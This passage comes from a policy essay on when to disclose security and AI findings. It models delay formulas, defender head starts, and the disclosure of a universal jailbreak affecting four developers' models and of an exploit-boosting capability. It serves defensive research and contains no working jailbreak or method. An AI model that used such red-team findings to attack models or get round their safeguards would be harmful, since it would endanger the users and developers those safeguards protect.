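Arora, Telang and Xu added two complications. When the developer also chooses how good the patch will be, more time does not always produce a better one. When some users can protect themselves without a patch, the planner should publish sooner, but this may harm the other users. In the example, if half the users disable the faulty feature as soon as the flaw is public, the developer has less damage to worry about, so after immediate publication it would patch on day 42 instead of day 30. Damage to the other half would then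 rise from 240 units to about 340.

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, give three conditions for this kind of disclosure to protect people. Attackers must not have the flaw yet, the developer must patch it before others find it, and users must be able to install the patch before attackers can turn it into an exploit. Landolt and colleagues think AI is undermining all three. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, which treats the release of an update as a disclosure, reaches a compatible result. It finds that disclosing can be the best policy only when attackers can search for unknown flaws cheaply. If searching is expensive, attackers may learn from the update about a flaw they would not have paid to find.

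### A rule for findings nobody can fix

For a dangerous capability there is no developer to hurry. The delay only has to last until publication does less harm, without losing too much of the good that publication would do. Let *H*₀ be the total extra harm from publishing today, and let that harm halve for every *h* days of waiting. Each day of waiting also loses a benefit *b*, because defenders lack the information and other researchers can't check it. If the finder waits *T* days:

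total cost = *H*₀ × 2^(−*T*/*h*) + *b* × *T*

Another day of waiting is worthwhile as long as it removes more harm than the benefit it loses. The harm removed per day is *H*₀ × 2^(−*T*/*h*) × ln 2 / *h*, where ln 2 is about 0.693. Setting this equal to *b* and solving for *T* gives the delay with the lowest total cost:

*T* = *h* × log₂(*H*₀ × ln 2 / (*b* × *h*))

The next table uses the illustrative values *H*₀ = 100 and *b* = 0.1, which mean that publishing today does as much harm as 1,000 days of waiting.

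| Half-life of the harm | Best delay | Total cost at that delay |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 136 days | 18 |
| 120 days | 304 days | 48 |
| 365 days | 338 days | 86 |
| 1,000 days | None | 100 |

With these numbers, the best delay grows as the half-life of the harm increases, peaks at about a year when the half-life is about 255 days, and then shrinks. With a half-life of 1,000 days, the first day of waiting removes 0.07 units of harm but loses 0.1 units of benefit, and each later day removes less harm for the same loss. The finder should then publish now or not at all. Publishing today does 100 units of harm. Never publishing loses the whole benefit, which is 73 units if the finding would have been useful for two years and 110 if it would have been useful for three. The finder should therefore keep the first finding secret and publish the second now.

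When some delay is already worthwhile, doubling *H*₀ or halving *b* in the formula adds exactly one half-life to it. Overestimating the harm by a factor of two therefore means publishing a month late if the finding has a 30-day half-life, and a year late if it has a 365-day half-life. Few people could estimate the harm from a new hacking method to within a factor of two, so the formula can't set a date by itself for slow-fading findings, though it can show a finder which estimates to argue about.

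### When the hazard rises first

Most seriously, the rule ignores that harm may rise before it fades. In the last section's invented example, the hazard was 10 units a month at first, 240 after four months and 60 after a year. Here we assume that each month of waiting loses 100 units of benefit, and we count only harm during the first year.

| Publish after | Harm | Benefit lost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
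| No delay | 1,700 | 0 | 1,700 |
| Six weeks | 1,620 | 150 | 1,770 |
| Four months | 1,200 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Ten months | 165 | 1,000 | 1,165 |
| Twelve months | 0 | 1,200 | 1,200 |

A finder who compared only the first month's hazard with the first month's lost benefit would publish at once, but waiting ten months is much better. A short delay can look like a sensible compromise and still be worse than either side's proposal. The worst choice in the table is a six-week delay, which loses some of the benefit and still makes the method public before most of the people who could misuse it have a good enough model.

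The rule also doesn't account for sudden changes, such as a new defence or somebody else publishing the same finding. It treats every day's benefit as equal, although a warning may be most useful in the first weeks, while people can still prepare. It adds up harm and benefit even when they fall on different people, and an average can hide a small chance of catastrophe. Finally, it doesn't account for the fact that a finder can end a delay on any day but can't undo publication, which is a reason to wait and learn more when the estimates are poor.

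### Releasing part of a finding

The simplest compromise between silence and full publication is to publish the result and withhold the method. In the formula, this lowers *b*, because people can already use part of the information. If the result alone provides half the benefit, *b* falls from 0.1 to 0.05. For a half-life of 120 days, the best delay for the method then grows from 304 days to 424, but the total loss falls from 48 units to 30. Publishing the result early is therefore worthwhile if it does less than about 18 units of harm by itself.

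*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes four levels of openness about an outside review of an AI developer: no information, a statement that the review took place, a summary and a detailed report. It suggests that evaluators disclose their access and limitations so that readers can judge how much to trust the findings. An evaluator who withholds a method can still disclose both. "The model succeeded at 40% of tasks" is more useful if readers also know that the evaluators had two weeks and could not switch off the safeguards.

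Vetted researchers can check the part that the public can't see. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests controlled environments in which evaluators test a company's safeguards under monitoring, with an audit trail and access limited to what they need and for a limited time. The same arrangement could let a researcher run a withheld method without keeping a copy. But each added researcher raises the risk of a leak. If each of 20 researchers has an independent 1% chance of leaking the method, the chance of at least one leak is about 18%. A finder could reduce that risk by letting three researchers see the whole method and showing the others only the results of tests they request.

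A hash commitment, the published fingerprint described earlier, lets a finder prove later that the finding was theirs. It removes one motive for publishing early but gives defenders no information they can use.

### Warning defenders first

Defenders can also get the information, or the model itself, before everyone else. Landolt and colleagues modelled an AI developer that decides how long to give defenders a new model before releasing it generally. A defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, release it and wait for users to install it, while an attacker needs only a working exploit. In their analysis, when both sides moved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview at the same time, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 on the paper's scale, and defenders were hardly better off. The best head start for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks, which brought the frequency back to 0.27.

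The 168-day figure is much less reliable than it looks. Landolt and colleagues estimated attackers' and defenders' abilities by asking GPT-5.1 to play five different security experts, whose errors are probably correlated. They chose the penalty for delay from the range in which an intermediate head start comes out best. With one flaw in the model instead of two, the best head start halves to 84 days. The model also keeps attackers one generation behind throughout, whereas GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, matched Mythos Preview at building certain exploits in less than five months. A head start does seem to help, but policy shouldn't be based on the 168-day figure.

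*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides some evidence from a real head start. It compares the named companies in Project Glasswing, which had early access to Mythos Preview, mainly with Chinese technology companies that Anthropic's terms excluded. The companies with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese ones, and took no longer than before to fix reported flaws. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%.

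The exploited share fell because more flaws were disclosed while the number exploited stayed the same. If attackers exploit 14 flaws out of 1,000 one year and 14 out of 2,800 the next, the share drops from 1.4% to 0.5% with no reduction in attacks. The study is good evidence that the extra disclosures did not give attackers more to exploit. It is weaker evidence that the head start prevented attacks, although some of the repaired flaws might have caused trouble later. Anthropic also chose the companies, Chinese companies follow different disclosure rules, and Mosk could not see when users installed the fixes.

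### A date for looking again

When nobody can say how long a hazard will last, the finder can commit to a review date. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) would require anyone restricting access to research material to complete a five-part form covering:

1. who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
2. how plausible the misuse is and how much harm to expect
3. whether redaction, aggregation or controlled access would reduce the risk
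4. how much the researchers will disclose, and to whom
5. a date or condition for reconsidering wider release

An incomplete form is a reason to refuse the restriction. This puts the burden on the person who wants secrecy, which is sensible for most research because researchers could otherwise hide weak work by claiming a vague danger. But something like a complete recipe for a weapon should stay secret while the form is completed.

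A good release condition is one that outsiders can check. Anthropic's "far stronger safeguards" fails this test, because only Anthropic can say when it has them. "The method improves success by less than five percentage points on each of the three best open-weight models" would pass if an independent tester measured this. The finder should also say in advance what happens if the review is late or nobody can agree. If the default is continued secrecy, the method can stay secret permanently just because a committee was too busy to decide.

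### A software flaw with a responsive maintainer

Thirty days from the report is a reasonable starting delay, because when GNOME's maintainers fix a flaw during the embargo, they usually do so within that time. A deadline also matters less here than in the 2008 model's usual case. In the example above, a developer that cared about all the damage to its users would patch on day 60 even without a deadline, and that is also the best day for everyone. With a responsive maintainer, the deadline mostly protects users in case the maintainer stops responding.

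The finder should publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, if someone else has published it, or if a patch comes out early, particularly one that many people can read. When attackers are already using the flaw, the common rule is seven days. Anthropic may shorten its 30-day wait after a patch if earlier publication would materially help defenders deal with ongoing attacks, and may extend the wait if an unusually large number of systems need the patch.

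A maintainer with a patch in testing deserves another two weeks. The finder should say at the start what evidence, beyond a promise, will earn the extension, such as a draft patch the finder can run. A flood of reports is also a reason for more time. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models repair as a queue in which overloaded staff also get worse at sorting reports, so a severe flaw may wait behind trivial ones. If the same mistake appears in 50 projects, the first one to publish a patch may expose the other 49. Anthropic's policy aims to give every affected maintainer the information and support they need before such a finding becomes public.

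The weakest assumption behind a 30-day deadline is that attackers will soon find the flaw themselves. By the earlier rule, a deadline that 5% of responsive maintainers miss reduces damage only if more than 5% of attackers already have the flaw. At the rediscovery rates from 2017, far fewer than 5% would have it after 30 days. Anthropic reports more rediscovery as models improve, but the case for 30 days would be much stronger if Anthropic published the rate.

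### A universal jailbreak that works on four developers' models

In this case, the finder should tell all four developers on the same day, publish a general account after 30 days, and keep the working jailbreak text and any harmful answers confidential. Thirty days is shorter than the older standard Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe, which is an embargo of a few months. But each developer can change its own servers without waiting for users to install anything, and the published account would not contain a usable jailbreak.

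The release date should not depend on the slowest developer. If each of the four developers has an independent 80% chance of blocking the jailbreak within 30 days, the chance that all four have done so by then is 41%. If the figure for each rises to 90% by day 60, there is a 34% chance that at least one has not. Waiting for all four could keep the public uninformed for months because one company never read the report.

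The account can instead give each developer's status on day 30: no answer, report confirmed, reported text blocked, or variants blocked too. Longpre and colleagues point to Vultron, a protocol that describes disclosure among several parties as a series of such states. The finder should also write to all four developers before joining any company's bounty programme, since its confidentiality agreement may stop the finder from warning the others.

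If the jailbreak is already circulating, the finder should publish the account at once, because users and officials need to know and withholding it no longer keeps much from attackers. A developer that is testing a filter against variants might get 14 more days. If the answers concern chemical or biological weapons, the finder should remove more detail about the technique before considering a longer delay for the whole account.

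This plan assumes that the general account won't help people rebuild the jailbreak, which is doubtful because many jailbreaks combine techniques that are already public. The finder can test the assumption by giving the draft account to one group of experienced testers and telling another group only that a jailbreak exists. If the first group succeeds in two hours and the second needs ten, the account reveals too much and the finder should shorten it. Even if both groups take about the same time, a handful of testers is too few to prove that the account is safe.

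### A capability finding with no fix

An outside evaluator might discover that organising several copies of a model in a particular way doubles the model's success at building exploits. The evaluator could warn AI developers and a government testing institute immediately, publish the improved score after 30 days, and withhold the method for 12 months, with a review every three months.

The delay is 12 months because open-weight models have recently lagged four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking. Publishing the method after six months could release it just as many more people become able to use it. A year leaves some time for defenders to respond and for others to work out similar methods. The formula gives delays of 304 to 368 days for half-lives between four months and a year, but these results don't independently support the choice because they depend on invented numbers.

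At each review, the evaluator should run the newest models with and without the method. If the method hardly helps any more, or somebody else has published it, the evaluator can release it early. If a defender needs the method to build a protection, vetted access is a better first step than publication. The evaluator has reason to wait longer if a new open-weight model benefits more from the method than older ones did, or if many defenders haven't started building protections. For a biological method with no treatment or vaccine expected soon, the first full review should come at 12 months, with no presumption that release will follow.

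The hazard may not have fallen after a year, because the same method may become more useful to attackers as models improve. The evaluator also can't make anyone use the year to prepare. If two reviews in a row show that defenders have done nothing, giving them more time is not a good enough reason for another extension.

### Who should decide

Finders gain credit from publishing and may lose it if someone else publishes first, so they have reason to underestimate the hazard of disclosure. Developers benefit from silence, so they have reason to exaggerate that hazard. Gleave's organisation FAR.AI, which tests models before their release, finds that AI companies listen to its reports but dispute the severity of the problems it describes and decide on their own when to update their safeguards. A company that discovers a dangerous capability in its own model is both finder and developer, and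 may want to advertise the capability while hiding the weaknesses in its safeguards.

For ordinary software flaws, a standard deadline largely solves this problem, because the finder chooses it before knowing which developer it will embarrass. A jailbreak that affects several companies needs a coordinator that none of them controls, such as the proposed clearing house. A capability finding needs individual judgement. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a committee with at least three members: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert in the field. The lead researcher knows the work best but also has the most to gain, so it would be better if the other two could overrule them. Because a committee takes time to assemble, the finder should keep the method private until it meets.

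Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest a safeguard for severity grades that would also suit release delays. A researcher who disagrees with a company's grade could appeal to an independent expert. The company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include the case in its published statistics. A company that often overruled experts on delays would have to explain why.

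### A record that outsiders can check

Google's Project Zero already publishes much of what an outsider would need for software. Its *Reporting Transparency 2025* lists when the team reported each flaw, when the developer fixed it, how many days that took, and when the first known user device received protection. The team plans to update the list weekly until developers have fixed every flaw it reported that year. The device column is particularly useful because a developer can call a flaw fixed weeks before the fix reaches anyone.

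AI findings need a few more entries. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed standard for reporting AI evaluations, asks for a timeline from running an evaluation to releasing its results, including who received them at each stage. This would show, for example, whether investors heard about a dangerous capability before the people who had to defend against it. It also asks why other evaluations were not published. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes publishing a log entry for every restriction, with the kind of material withheld, the level of disclosure, the review date and the names of the committee members who signed.

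None of this shows whether the delay was a good decision, so the finder should also record the estimates behind it, including the expected harm, how soon others were likely to make the same discovery, and what defenders were supposed to do in the meantime. The finder can keep these estimates private if necessary, but should publish them when the restriction ends. Each extension should have its own entry saying who asked for it and why.

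Outsiders can't learn much from one case, because a good decision can turn out badly. They can learn more by comparing a finder's estimates with what happened across many cases. If a finder expected others to discover one in ten of its findings during the embargo, others should have discovered about 20 out of 200. If they discovered 60, its embargoes were probably too long. This comparison works only if the record includes findings the finder never released, so the finder needs to record every finding on the day its restriction begins.
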